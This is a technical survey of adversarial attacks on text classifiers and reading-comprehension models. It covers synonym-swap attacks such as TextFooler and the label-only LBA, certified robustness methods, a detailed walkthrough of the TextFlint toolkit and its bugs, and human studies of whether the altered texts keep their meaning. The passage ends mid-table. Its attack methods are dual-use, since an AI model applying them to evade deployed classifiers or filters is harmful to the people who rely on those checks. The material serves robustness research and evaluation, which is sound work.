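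The genetic attack lowered accuracy less, though its IMDB figure comes from only 50 reviews, so the standard error is about seven points. It also took about 43 minutes per review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 16 for BERT-Attack. Its smaller effect is probably due in part to its rules, which allow only four candidates per word after the language model's check and cap the number of changes. An attack's score therefore depends on which substitutions it allows as well as how well it searches. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's similarity check, BERT's accuracy on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. Human judges are needed to assess whether the altered texts keep their meaning.

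BERT held up better than networks that had only pre-trained word vectors. TextFooler reduced accuracy on IMDB to 0.0% for a convolutional network, 0.3% for an LSTM and 13.6% for BERT, and on AG News to 1.5%, 3.8% and 12.5%. These models differ in architecture and size as well as pre-training, so the comparison is only weak evidence that pre-training helps. Size alone seems to matter little, since the larger version of BERT scored 12.4% on IMDB under BERT-Attack, one percentage point more than the smaller version.

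### The worst case and a single draw

A fixed swap, such as TextFlint's WordNet-based SwapSyn, tests the model on one of the allowed rewordings of each text. An attack searches for a rewording that the model gets wrong and counts the text as a failure if it finds one, so its score reflects the worst case found.

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of a text's allowed versions, and a tester tries $k$ versions drawn independently. The chance of at least one failure is

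$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The table compares two invented models. Model A fails on 5% of the versions of every text. Model B fails on 10% of the versions of half the texts and on no versions of the other half.

| Versions tried | Model A: texts with a failure | Model B: texts with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Both models score 95% on a single draw, so a fixed swap cannot distinguish them. After 100 tries, model A's accuracy is 1% and model B's is 50%. A model can therefore score well on SwapSyn and very badly under TextFooler, and the TextFooler score does not estimate how often ordinary rewording would mislead the model.

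Real attacks use the result of each query to choose the next, so they find failures faster than independent random draws would. Jin and colleagues tested how much the word ranking contributes by changing the same share of words but choosing them at random. BERT's accuracy was then 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% under the full attack. The program still searched for the most damaging replacement for each word, so this test was not a single random draw. Ren and colleagues instead replaced words with random synonyms until the label changed. Their convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB was 45.4% under this method and 5.5% under PWWS, even though random replacement changed almost six times as many words.

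Altered texts also lose much of their effect when given to a different model. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled the convolutional network and 87.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM. These reviews were much like a fixed test for BERT, since the search had never queried BERT.

Models with a common origin may share more of their mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Texts altered to fool one size of BERT reduced the other size's accuracy to between 43% and 45%, while texts altered to fool ESIM, an LSTM-based network, reduced the accuracy of the two BERTs to about 60%. However, the two BERTs share their training data and basic architecture as well as a pre-training objective. The pattern was also less consistent on IMDB.

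### Guarantees over every allowed swap

A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe, since a better search might have succeeded. Certified robustness requires a proof that the model gives the right label to every text in the allowed set.

Jia and colleagues obtained such proofs with interval bound propagation, which follows a range of possible values through the network. For each word, the method records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate across the vectors of all permitted replacements, then calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer could produce. Suppose a network computes a score $2a - b$ and answers "positive" when the score is above 0. If the swaps allow $a$ to lie between 0.2 and 0.5 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, the score lies between 0.1 and 0.9. This proves that the answer is "positive" for every combination of swaps without listing them.

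The ranges also cover combinations of values that no actual words produce, and this slack grows from layer to layer. The method therefore proves almost nothing about an ordinarily trained network. Jia and colleagues dealt with this by training the network to reduce a mixture of its normal loss and the upper limit on its loss over all allowed swaps. Their results for a convolutional network on IMDB were:

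| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly swapped examples added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two columns. For the last network, they differ by less than a point, so even a perfect attack would lower accuracy by less than a point more. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

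Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same technique to synonyms and single characters and reports comparable accuracy on unaltered text, so the size of the loss may depend on the task and on how many swaps the guarantee has to cover.

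The proof doesn't cover swaps outside the allowed set, such as words that only BERT-Attack would propose. A model also can't simply treat all neighbouring words as identical to ignore synonym swaps altogether, because this would merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours connect 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

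Interval bounds have not worked for BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they grow exponentially with the depth of the network and become too loose to use. The paper's own method certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews. The paper also reports that SAFER, a competing method, gained some robustness but reduced ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82%.

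### Attacks and guarantees since 2025

Newer attacks need less information from the model. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees only the label, as with many commercial services, and can make only a limited number of queries. The attack first swaps random words for random synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many original words as it can. It then keeps trying other synonyms in the changed positions. It favours positions that have often produced a wrong label and versions that stay fluent and close to the original, and it queries the model only with the versions it accepts.

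With 100 queries per AG News item, this attack succeeded against BERT on 78% of items, while TextFooler succeeded on 16% even though it uses the model's probabilities. In the paper, four older label-only attacks had the same success rate as the new one, presumably because all five start with the same random step. If so, a short run of random swaps is enough to find a mistake in most texts, as the calculation for model A would suggest. The new attack improved on the others by leaving fewer words changed, 14.3% compared with at least 25.4%.

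Newer searches are not always stronger. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, returned to genetic algorithms and removed the limits on part of speech and similarity. Their attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5% on MR, but only from 95.1% to 73.2% on AG News. Seven years earlier, TextFooler had reduced a similar BERT model's accuracy there to 12.5%, though it changed 22% of the words, compared with 12% for the new attack. Singh and colleagues did not include TextFooler in their comparison.

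Some newer attacks target models that classify a text from a written instruction. Guo and colleagues attacked three of these, including a small version of GPT-4o. On MR, they had to change 19.8% of the words to make the GPT-4o model misclassify a text, compared with 11.4% for Vicuna, an older open model. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) also attacks such models, and it uses language models to write the altered texts.

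Work on guarantees for small networks continues. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) trained convolutional and LSTM networks to limit both how fast their output changes with the input and how sharply that rate changes. They report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on a set of Yahoo questions, 23.4 points above an earlier method. This figure is in fact accuracy under one particular attack, and it counts only questions that the network answered correctly before the attack. The network's ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, so it answered about 57% of all questions correctly under attack. The same conversion gives 49% for the earlier method, which reduces the gain to about eight points.

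For large language models, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, replaced the exact proof with a statistical one. Their system makes many copies of a text, keeps $s$ of its $n$ words in each copy and replaces the rest with synonyms. It discards copies whose meaning seems to have strayed, and the model's most frequent answer becomes the system's answer. If an attacker changes $d$ words, the chance that a copy keeps at least one of them is

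$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

The answer is safe, at a chosen level of confidence, if its lead over every other answer is more than $2\gamma\Delta$. The factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how reliably the replacements preserve the meaning. For a 20-word text with four words kept and $\gamma$ cautiously set to 1, one changed word requires a lead of 40 percentage points and two require 74. Three would require more than 100, which is impossible. A 90 to 10 vote, with enough copies to make sampling error small, would therefore certify the answer against any two changes. This guarantee covers the vote, not the model's answer to a single text. It also applies to a shortened input, because a language model first selects the most informative words.

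## How TextFlint generates the tests and reports the results

TextFlint runs both fixed alterations and search-based attacks from a single command. The user supplies a dataset and a short configuration file, and the toolkit writes altered copies of the data to disk. If the user also connects a model, TextFlint can attack it and report how its scores change. *TextFlint* divides this work into input, generation and report layers.

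TextFlint has 20 general transformations, such as typing errors and synonym swaps, and 60 that are each designed for one task. The paper covers 12 tasks in English and Chinese. The toolkit also includes 16 attack recipes, which reuse code from TextAttack. The developers ran the transformations on 24 well-known datasets and published the resulting 6,903 altered datasets, so users can download tests instead of generating them.

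### The input layer

A question-answering record contains a passage, a question and an answer, while a sentiment record has only a text and a label. TextFlint converts each record into a Sample, an object that stores its parts in a common form and provides basic operations such as inserting or replacing words. The running example would enter the toolkit like this (in a real file, each record takes up one line):

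```
{"context": "Arle lies on a wide river. Maria Voss designed
   the bridge at Arle, which opened in 1931. Before that,
   people crossed by ferry.",
 "question": "Who designed the bridge at Arle?",
 "answers": [{"text": "Maria Voss", "answer_start": 27}],
 "title": "Arle",
 "is_impossible": false}
```

The number 27 is the position of the answer's first character, counting from 0. TextFlint splits the passage into 28 tokens, including punctuation, and finds that the answer covers tokens 7 and 8. It marks those two so that word-swapping transformations do not change them. If a transformation inserts words before the answer, the Sample shifts the recorded position forward by the same number of tokens, so the altered records can also serve as training data.

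The other three parts of the input layer are simpler. A Dataset holds the samples and reads and writes the files. A FlintModel is a wrapper that the user writes around a model, in any deep-learning framework, so that the toolkit can ask for predictions. Only attacks and reports need one. The Config lists what to do, and a minimal version for both alterations is:

```
{
  "task": "MRC",
  "out_dir": "./results/",
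  "fields": "context",
  "random_seed": 1,
  "trans_methods": ["SwapSynWordNet", "AddSentDiverse"],
  "trans_config": {"SwapSynWordNet": {"trans_p": 0.1}}
}
```

"MRC" stands for machine reading comprehension, and `trans_p` is the share of words to change. The line with `fields` is easy to forget. TextFlint by default looks for a field named "x", which sentiment records have and reading-comprehension records do not, and it stops with an error if the field is missing. The user then runs:

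```
textflint --dataset input.json --config config.json
```

Without a `trans_methods` line, TextFlint runs every transformation allowed for the task. A nested list in `trans_methods` makes a pipeline, so `[["AddSentDiverse", "SwapSynWordNet"]]` would add a distractor and then swap synonyms in the result. This resembles the combination that badly hurt RoBERTa in Maharana and Bansal's experiments, but they put the synonyms in the sentence containing the answer, whereas SwapSyn may change any sentence, including the distractor.

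### The generation layer

A Transformation alters text by applying fixed rules, and an AttackRecipe does so by running a search. A Subpopulation selects part of the dataset without changing the text, for example the longest 20% of passages or the texts that contain a negation, so that the user can see whether the model does worse there. The fourth component, the Validator, scores the altered texts.

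TextFlint has five transformations specific to reading comprehension. One is AddSentDiverse, two reword the question, one alters the sentence that contains the answer, and one rotates the order of the sentences in the passage. Synonym substitution is one of the general transformations.

### How SwapSyn chooses words and synonyms

SwapSyn comes in two versions. One takes its replacements from WordNet and the other takes them from GloVe vectors. The WordNet version works as follows:

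1. It skips punctuation, stop words and the marked words of the answer.
2. For each remaining word, it looks up every WordNet sense with the same part of speech and collects the synonyms, leaving out phrases of several words.
3. It keeps one synonym per word, unless the user has asked for several altered versions of each text.
4. It works out how many words to change and replaces that many.

By default, TextFlint changes 10% of the tokens, rounded down, with a minimum of one and a maximum of ten. The passage about Arle has 28 tokens, so two words change. In a 250-token passage, the maximum of ten is only 4% of the tokens, so the test gets milder as texts get longer. A user who wants a constant share has to raise the maximum.

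A synonym can match a word's part of speech and still have the wrong meaning. In WordNet, the synonyms of the noun "bridge" include "span", for the structure, and "bridgework", for the dental sense. TextFlint's lookup function is named after the Lesk algorithm, a 1986 method for working out which sense of a word a sentence uses, but it only filters by part of speech and ignores the sentence.

Grammar is a second problem. WordNet lists words in their base form, and TextFlint inserts them without adjusting the ending. For "designed", the candidates are "plan", "project", "contrive" and also "design", because the program rejects a candidate only if its spelling is identical to the word in the text. One possible result is:

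> Arle lies on a wide river. Maria Voss plan the span at Arle, which opened in 1931. Before that, people crossed by ferry.

The toolkit has a function that restores inflected forms, but SwapSyn does not call it. A drop in score on this test therefore reflects the model's sensitivity to bad grammar or a wrong word sense as well as to synonyms. This matters when comparing pre-training objectives, because replaced-token detection trains a model to detect words like "plan" in this position.

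The choice of synonym may also vary between runs. The program stores the candidates in a Python set and keeps the first one. By default, Python can order the set differently each time the program starts, and the random seed in the configuration file does not control this order. Anyone comparing several models should generate the altered files once and test every model on them.

### How AddSentDiverse builds a distractor without people

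TextFlint first discards questions that the passage does not answer. It then uses spaCy, a text analysis library, to label each word of the question with its part of speech and, for names, the type of thing named.

Next the program tries to alter each word, applying rules in a fixed order. It starts with a short table of special cases, which turns "US" into "UK" and "largest" into "smallest". It then tries Jia and Liang's WordNet antonyms and GloVe neighbours, excluding neighbours with the same stem. If a name has no usable neighbour, the program uses a fixed word for that type of name, such as "Berlin" for a place or "Acme" for an organisation. It doesn't change certain listed words, including "war", "kind" and "bowl", and never introduces a word that the question already contains.

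In the running example, only the town changes, so the altered question is "Who designed the bridge at Brenk?" A parser then breaks the question into phrases, and the program tries a list of patterns until one fits. This question fits the pattern "who" followed by a verb phrase, so the program replaces "who" with the fake answer to get "Jeff Dean designed the bridge at Brenk."

TextFlint has nothing in place of Jia and Liang's crowdworkers, and its code contains three weaknesses that a human check might have caught.

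The most serious is that the program never checks whether the question has changed. Suppose "Arle" is too rare to be in the list of neighbours and spaCy fails to recognise it as a place. No rule then applies. Jia and Liang's program gives up in this situation, but TextFlint's carries on and inserts:

> Jeff Dean designed the bridge at Arle.

The passage now gives two answers to the question, but only one is in the answer key. A model that returns "Jeff Dean" is marked wrong even though the passage supports that answer. Rare names are common in Wikipedia articles, so this could happen fairly often, particularly with short questions that have few other words to change.

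The position of the distractor is the second weakness. The code is meant to insert it directly before the sentence with the answer, and it finds that sentence by counting tokens. It passes over a sentence only if the running total of tokens is less than the answer's position. The first sentence about Arle has seven tokens and "Maria" is token number 7. Since 7 is not less than 7, the program stops one sentence too early. The distractor therefore goes at the very front of the passage, before the sentence about the river:

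> Jeff Dean designed the bridge at Brenk. Arle lies on a wide river. Maria Voss designed the bridge at Arle, which opened in 1931. Before that, people crossed by ferry.

This happens whenever the answer begins its sentence, unless that sentence is the first in the passage. The program also uses the words of the wrong sentence to determine the answer's type. For "who" questions, a backup rule still produces the fake answer "Jeff Dean", but for other questions the fake answer may be of the wrong type, which makes the distractor easier to reject.

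The third is a small mistake in the list of rules. Two rules for names share a key in a Python dictionary, so the second overwrites the first. The first accepted only neighbours with the same part of speech, but the second accepts any neighbour, so a word that isn't a name can replace a name.

A distractor that answers the question makes a model look worse than it is, while one that is ungrammatical or gives an implausible answer is probably easier to ignore and so makes the model look better. All models receive the same distractors, so these faults affect comparisons between models less than they affect the size of each model's drop in score.

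### The five Validator measures

The Validator compares each altered text with the original using five automatic measures. According to *Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing*, the documentation published with the TextFlint package, these scores are used to filter out unacceptable texts. However, the generator does not discard any texts based on the scores, and by default it runs no validators.

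| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Measures how poorly GPT-2, a next-word model, predicts the altered text | A fluent sentence can be false or change the answer |
| Replacement ratio | Divides the longest sequence of words that both texts share, in order, by the text's length | "Bridge" to "tunnel" costs the same as "bridge" to "span" |
| Edit distance | Counts the characters to insert, delete or replace, divided by length | "Bridge" to "fridge" costs 1, but "designed" to "planned" costs 5 |
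| Sentence-encoder similarity | Turns both texts into vectors and measures how close they are | One changed name hardly moves the vector of a long passage |
| BLEU | Measures how many of the altered text's short word sequences also occur in the original | Any new word in the same place gets the same score |

Perplexity is the exponential of the next-word loss per token. If $L_{\text{next}}$ is the loss on a text of $n$ tokens, then

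$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L_{\text{next}}/n}.$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Perplexity is the only one of the five measures that uses the altered text alone, and it is the best suited to detecting ungrammatical text such as "Maria Voss plan the span". It may also penalise a correct but unusual synonym.

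BLEU comes from machine translation. It calculates the share of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words and takes their geometric mean, with a penalty for texts that are too short. If "Maria Voss designed the bridge at Arle" becomes "Maria Voss planned the bridge at Arle", the shares are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4. Ignoring the full stop, the score is

$$\left(\tfrac{6}{7} \times \tfrac{4}{6} \times \tfrac{2}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.49.$$

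"Maria Voss demolished the bridge at Arle" also scores 0.49. BLEU measures overlap with the original wording, and a synonym swap deliberately changes some of that wording.

The paper names Google's Universal Sentence Encoder as the sentence encoder, but the class in the package is DeCLUTREncoder, which is named after a different encoder. Two encoders can give different similarity scores for the same pair of texts, so a threshold that works for one may not work for the other.

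None of the measures uses the question, so they cannot detect a distractor that answers it. The harmless sentence about Brenk and the faulty one about Arle, each inserted at the front of the passage, both leave all 28 original tokens unchanged and in order, so the replacement ratio is the same. BLEU is also the same, because it does not count repeats of a sequence beyond the number in the original. The edit distance is slightly lower for the faulty version, which adds 39 characters instead of 40. Both sentences are equally grammatical, so perplexity should hardly differ, and the encoder would probably rate the faulty passage as more similar to the original because it mentions no new town. Any threshold that accepts the Brenk sentence will most likely accept the Arle sentence too.

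A program could catch this fault by checking that at least one word of the question had changed, but finding errors in meaning generally requires human judges. TextFlint's developers had people rate samples from each transformation for plausibility and grammar, and they use the ratings to give each result a confidence score.

### Why each transformation has its own original score

TextFlint's results give a separate original score for every transformation, even when the model and dataset are the same, because the generator saves a text only when the transformation succeeds. It then stores the altered text in one file and the original in another.

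TextFlint's output file names include the number of examples the transformation altered. The package documentation has an example with two sentences, "Titanic is my favorite movie." and "I don't like the actor Tim Hill". The typing-error transformation can alter both, so its files are `ori_Keyboard_2.json` and `trans_Keyboard_2.json`. The file names for swapping named entities have a 1 instead, because that transformation altered only one sentence. AddSentDiverse likewise leaves out every unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 and any question that fits none of its patterns, while SwapSyn needs only one replaceable word in the passage.

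A model's score on the altered questions should be compared with its score on the originals of those same questions, because the questions a rule can alter may be easier or harder than the rest. Suppose a rule can alter 600 of 1,000 questions, and a model scores 90 on the originals of those 600 and 70 on the other 400, or 82 overall. If it scores 72 on the altered versions, it retains 72/90, or 80%, of its original score. Dividing by the overall score instead would give 88% and understate the drop.

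Models can still be compared on the same test, but two transformations may involve different questions, so a larger drop under one does not prove that it is the harsher alteration. If the user asks for several altered versions per text, TextFlint saves each version but only one copy of the original. A passage with many possible synonyms then counts several times in the altered score but only once in the original score. Keeping the default of one version avoids this.

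### The report layer

The Analyzer collects the model's results on transformed data, attacks and subpopulations, and examines gender and location bias. The ReportGenerator presents the results in a PDF or LaTeX document with three charts. A radar chart gives an overview of the model's linguistic abilities, a second chart groups the transformations by linguistic category, and a bar chart shows the result for each transformation.

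The categories come from linguistics. SwapSyn falls under relations between words, such as synonymy and antonymy. AddSentDiverse falls under pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning, because the developers treat its false statement as a breach of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should not say what they believe to be untrue. This grouping is less helpful for finding out why a model fails. Pragmatics also includes added punctuation and Twitter-style text, and a model that fails on those is oversensitive, whereas one that accepts the distractor is overstable. An average over the category would mix the two kinds of failure, so the bar for each transformation is more informative.

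### Other toolkits, and whether TextFlint is still maintained

Other toolkits automate different parts of this work. TextAttack concentrates on the search, building each attack from a goal, constraints, a source of candidate changes and a search method, which users can replace separately. CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) leaves more to the user, who writes templates for test sentences and specifies how the model's answer should respond to each change. Robustness Gym (2021) combines subpopulations, transformations, attacks and ready-made test sets, much as TextFlint does, and TextFlint's documentation credits it for the subpopulations. RobTest (2023) organises its tests by model capability and controls how heavily it alters each text, whereas in TextFlint this depends on the settings of each transformation.

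TextFlint has an advantage for testing a fine-tuned reading-comprehension model with both synonym substitutions and distracting sentences, because it includes both and tracks the answer's position. TextAttack would be the better choice for a worst-case test of a classifier, since TextFlint's attack recipes are built on it.

TextFlint appears to be dormant. The repository for *TextFlint: Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing* (2021) opened in March 2021 and last changed on 27 September 2022, according to a catalogue of open-source software that last checked it in March 2025. The code was still available then under an open licence, and the repository had 643 GitHub stars and six open issues.

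TextFlint's age makes it harder to run. It loads its own copy of a spaCy model and finds the tagger, parser and name recogniser by their position in that model's list of components. A user who substitutes a newer spaCy model has to check that the order is the same, or the program could call the wrong component. According to its documentation, AddSentDiverse also needs a Java installation to run its parser.

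No single toolkit seems to have replaced TextFlint. Much of the newer work tests models that answer from a written prompt, and the tools for this have their own synonym functions. For example, LangCheck is a Python library that can swap synonyms in a list of prompts. It also changes 10% of the words by default, but it sets no maximum, so it changes the same share of words in long prompts as in short ones. Its input is plain text with no marked answer to protect, so anyone using it on a reading passage would have to make sure that an answer such as "Maria Voss" stayed unchanged.

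## Human judgements of whether the altered texts are fair tests

A model's score on altered text can fall because the model makes mistakes, or because the alteration changes the right answer while the answer key stays the same. Label preservation means that the original answer is still right after the alteration. In the running example, changing "designed" to "planned" preserves the label, but changing it to "demolished" does not. A model that stops answering "Maria Voss" after the second change has read the passage correctly but is marked wrong.

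Several research teams have asked people to judge altered texts, but only some of the questions they put to people bear on label preservation.

### TextFlint's ratings

TextFlint's developers drew 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each transformation in each task. Three native speakers, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, rated the texts from 1 to 5 for plausibility (whether a text is reasonable and reads as if a native speaker wrote it) and grammaticality (whether it has syntax errors). Across all transformations, average grammaticality fell from 3.95 for the original texts to 3.83 for the altered ones, and average plausibility fell from 3.85 to 3.79. The developers concluded that people find the altered texts acceptable.

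*TextFlint* gives 0.48 as the largest fall in plausibility for any transformation. However, the same paper shows a fall of 0.60, from 4.14 to 3.54, for a transformation that joins unrelated sentences.

These are the ratings for word swaps in reading comprehension and in inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another:

| Swap | Task | Plausibility | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
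| Synonyms (word vectors) | Reading comprehension | 3.36 → 3.51 | 3.76 → 3.70 |
| Antonyms (WordNet) | Reading comprehension | 3.36 → 3.23 | 3.76 → 3.64 |
| Synonyms (word vectors) | Inference | 3.79 → 3.46 | 3.68 → 3.67 |
| Antonyms (WordNet) | Inference | 3.69 → 3.82 | 3.58 → 3.60 |

The synonym swap raised the average plausibility rating of reading passages by 0.15, but this is probably noise. The average for the unaltered passages ranges from 3.32 to 3.50, depending on which transformation they were paired with.

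The antonym rows are more informative, because replacing words with their opposites hardly changes the ratings on either scale. In inference, the antonym swap even scored higher than the synonym swap. Neither scale measures whether the original answer is still right. "Maria Voss demolished the bridge at Arle" is plausible and grammatical, so it would deserve high marks on both. The ratings therefore show that the texts are readable, but they are not evidence that the original labels still hold.

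The WordNet version of SwapSyn has even less support from human ratings. The paper's tables give ratings for it on only one task, part-of-speech tagging, where plausibility fell from 3.68 to 3.45 and grammaticality rose from 3.72 to 3.75.

### Do the substitutions keep the meaning?

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people directly about meaning. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE (which, like BERT-Attack, takes its replacements from BERT) on BERT models fine-tuned for AG News and for Yelp reviews. For each attack, Mechanical Turk workers saw 100 word pairs and another 100 changes in a fragment of about eleven words, with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the change preserves the meaning. Ten workers judged each word pair and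 five judged each fragment.

In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. They had apparently judged whether both words fit the sentence. Hauser and colleagues added an example and a warning to the instructions, and included test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" to catch careless workers.

| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Changes rated 5 or more in context |
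|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A score of 5 means "somewhat agree". PWWS scored about as well as TextFooler on isolated pairs, but its score fell by more than a point in context. The synonyms it takes from WordNet are often related to a sense of the original word that the sentence does not use.

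Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every change in it is valid. If $q$ is the share of valid changes and $p(i)$ is the probability that an attack changes $i$ words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i}.$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words 5.8% and one that changes three 1.4%. The average validity over all attacks is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The paper's headline result that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these averages.

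That figure comes from a formula that assumes the changes in a text are independent, not from people judging whole texts. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together. The estimate could also be too low, because some texts may have words that are easier to replace than others. Suppose 48% of changes are valid in half of all texts and none are valid in the other half. The overall share is still 24%, but 11.5% of two-word attacks are valid instead of 5.8%.

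A bigger problem is that an attack can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. If "striker" in a football report becomes "assailant", the sentence's meaning changes, but the report still belongs under sports, and a classifier that moves it to world news is wrong. The 96% to 99% figure therefore overstates how many attacks are unfair, if a fair attack is one that preserves the label. The overstatement is probably larger for news topics than for sentiment.

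In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring whether a synonym swap changes the correct label. Their attack constructs variants of a test sentence and looks for one in which a single synonym swap changes a model's prediction. They took 100 successful attacks on film reviews and asked three annotators for the sentiment of each text before and after the swap. The annotators' verdict stayed the same for 85% of the swaps in the original test sentences and 71% of those in the constructed variants.

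One substitution from a list of near neighbours coincided with a different human verdict in 15% to 29% of cases. Some of these differences will be ordinary inconsistency between annotators. The program also favoured pairs that the model scores very differently, such as "bad" and "unhealthy", so the rate for randomly chosen synonyms could be lower. Even so, the swaps came from the same lists that Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used for their certified training. A network with a perfect certificate would keep the same label after any swap on those lists, including swaps that change a human reader's verdict.

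### Why the filters let bad synonyms through

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause of such low ratings. They examined 4,140 AG News texts in which PWWS had fooled BERT by replacing a total of 26,600 words. For each replacement, a program identified the original word's WordNet sense in context and checked whether the new word was a synonym in that sense.

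Only 20% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text. Another 75% were synonyms of the word in some other sense, and about 4% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. Chiang and Lee give the example of "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for this sense of "recommend", but it also lists "urge" and "advocate", which belong to the sense of pushing for something.

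These shares are rough because programs make mistakes in identifying word senses, and WordNet's distinctions are so fine that a synonym from a neighbouring sense can still be acceptable. But the human ratings for PWWS fell when workers saw the context, which supports the same conclusion and does not depend on WordNet's categories.

Other sources of candidates did worse. Among 30 neighbours of a word in the vectors that TextFooler uses, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense. Among BERT's 30 best guesses for a hidden word, an average of 0.08 were synonyms in the right sense. About 27 to 29 of the 30 had no relation to the original word listed in WordNet. Chiang and Lee regard nearly all of these as invalid, but they did not ask people to judge them, and WordNet certainly omits some good substitutes.

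Attacks rely on filters to remove the bad candidates. Chiang and Lee tested three:

- **Similarity of word vectors.** They scored how well this separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, with 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for chance. It scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than a real synonym is. A stricter threshold therefore lets through more bad grammar.
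- **Similarity of sentence vectors.** Texts with up to ten words replaced by random common words still had a similarity of roughly 0.80 or more to the original, while attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms.
- **A grammar checker.** They put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct texts. The checker, LanguageTool, reported an average of 0.97 errors.

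The second result also applies to the sentence-encoder score in TextFlint's Validator.

### Stricter limits and an anomaly detector

If many successful attacks rely on bad replacements, stricter rules should make the attacks fail more often. Hauser and colleagues found a loophole in TextFooler's rules. Each time TextFooler changes a word, it compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. They closed the loophole and then raised the thresholds.

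In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) reran the attacks with a different kind of limit, requiring a detector to put the probability that each text was an attack below 0.5. They argue that most texts that fool these models are unnatural and would not occur in practice, so success on them is weak evidence about robustness. The detector, built to find such texts automatically, is a BERT classifier trained in two stages. It first learned to tell original texts from texts with a single round of artificial changes, which for TextFooler meant random WordNet swaps, and then to tell originals from texts produced by the full attack.

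All the figures below are for attacks on BERT:

| Attack | Data | New limit | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | AG News | Compare with the original text | 85.0% | 25.0% |
| TextFooler | AG News | The same, with higher thresholds | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| TextFooler | Yelp | Compare with the original text | 90.5% | 49.2% |
| TextFooler | Yelp | The same, with higher thresholds | 90.5% | 11.1% |
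| TextFooler | IMDB | Pass the detector | 86.6% | 40.4% |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | Pass the detector | 87.5% | 18.9% |

These rules exclude good replacements along with bad ones, and any extra rule leaves the search with fewer options, so the 77.5-point fall in the success rate on AG News does not mean that 77.5% of the texts were unfair. Hauser and colleagues note that workers accepted some changes with low similarity scores. The detector has a similar limitation because it was trained to recognise altered text, which is not the same as text that people find unnatural or text with a different label. Wang and colleagues report no human ratings. The detector also flagged between 3% and 19% of ordinary texts as TextFooler attacks, depending on the dataset.

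The table shows that a figure such as "BERT fails on 85% of texts" depends heavily on the rules of the attack. The original rules allow many replacements that people reject.

The attacks may work partly because they insert words that are rare in the fine-tuning data. In AG News, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 736 times in that data, and the median word it inserted occurred 18 times. Hauser and colleagues therefore fine-tuned BERT on texts with random similar words mixed in, which lowered TextFooler's success from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp. They then added a second step, in which the system makes eight copies of each incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each at random and combines the model's outputs. Success fell below 5% on both datasets, and ordinary accuracy dropped by less than one point. However, the attacker in this test queried only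 the model, so one who could query the whole system might do better.

### People and distracting sentences

Distracting sentences have a much better human baseline, because Jia and Liang asked people to do the task itself. Three crowdworkers read each passage and copied out the answer to the question, and the majority answer counted.

| Test | Human F1 | Human retained share | Average retained share, sixteen models |
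|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6 | | |
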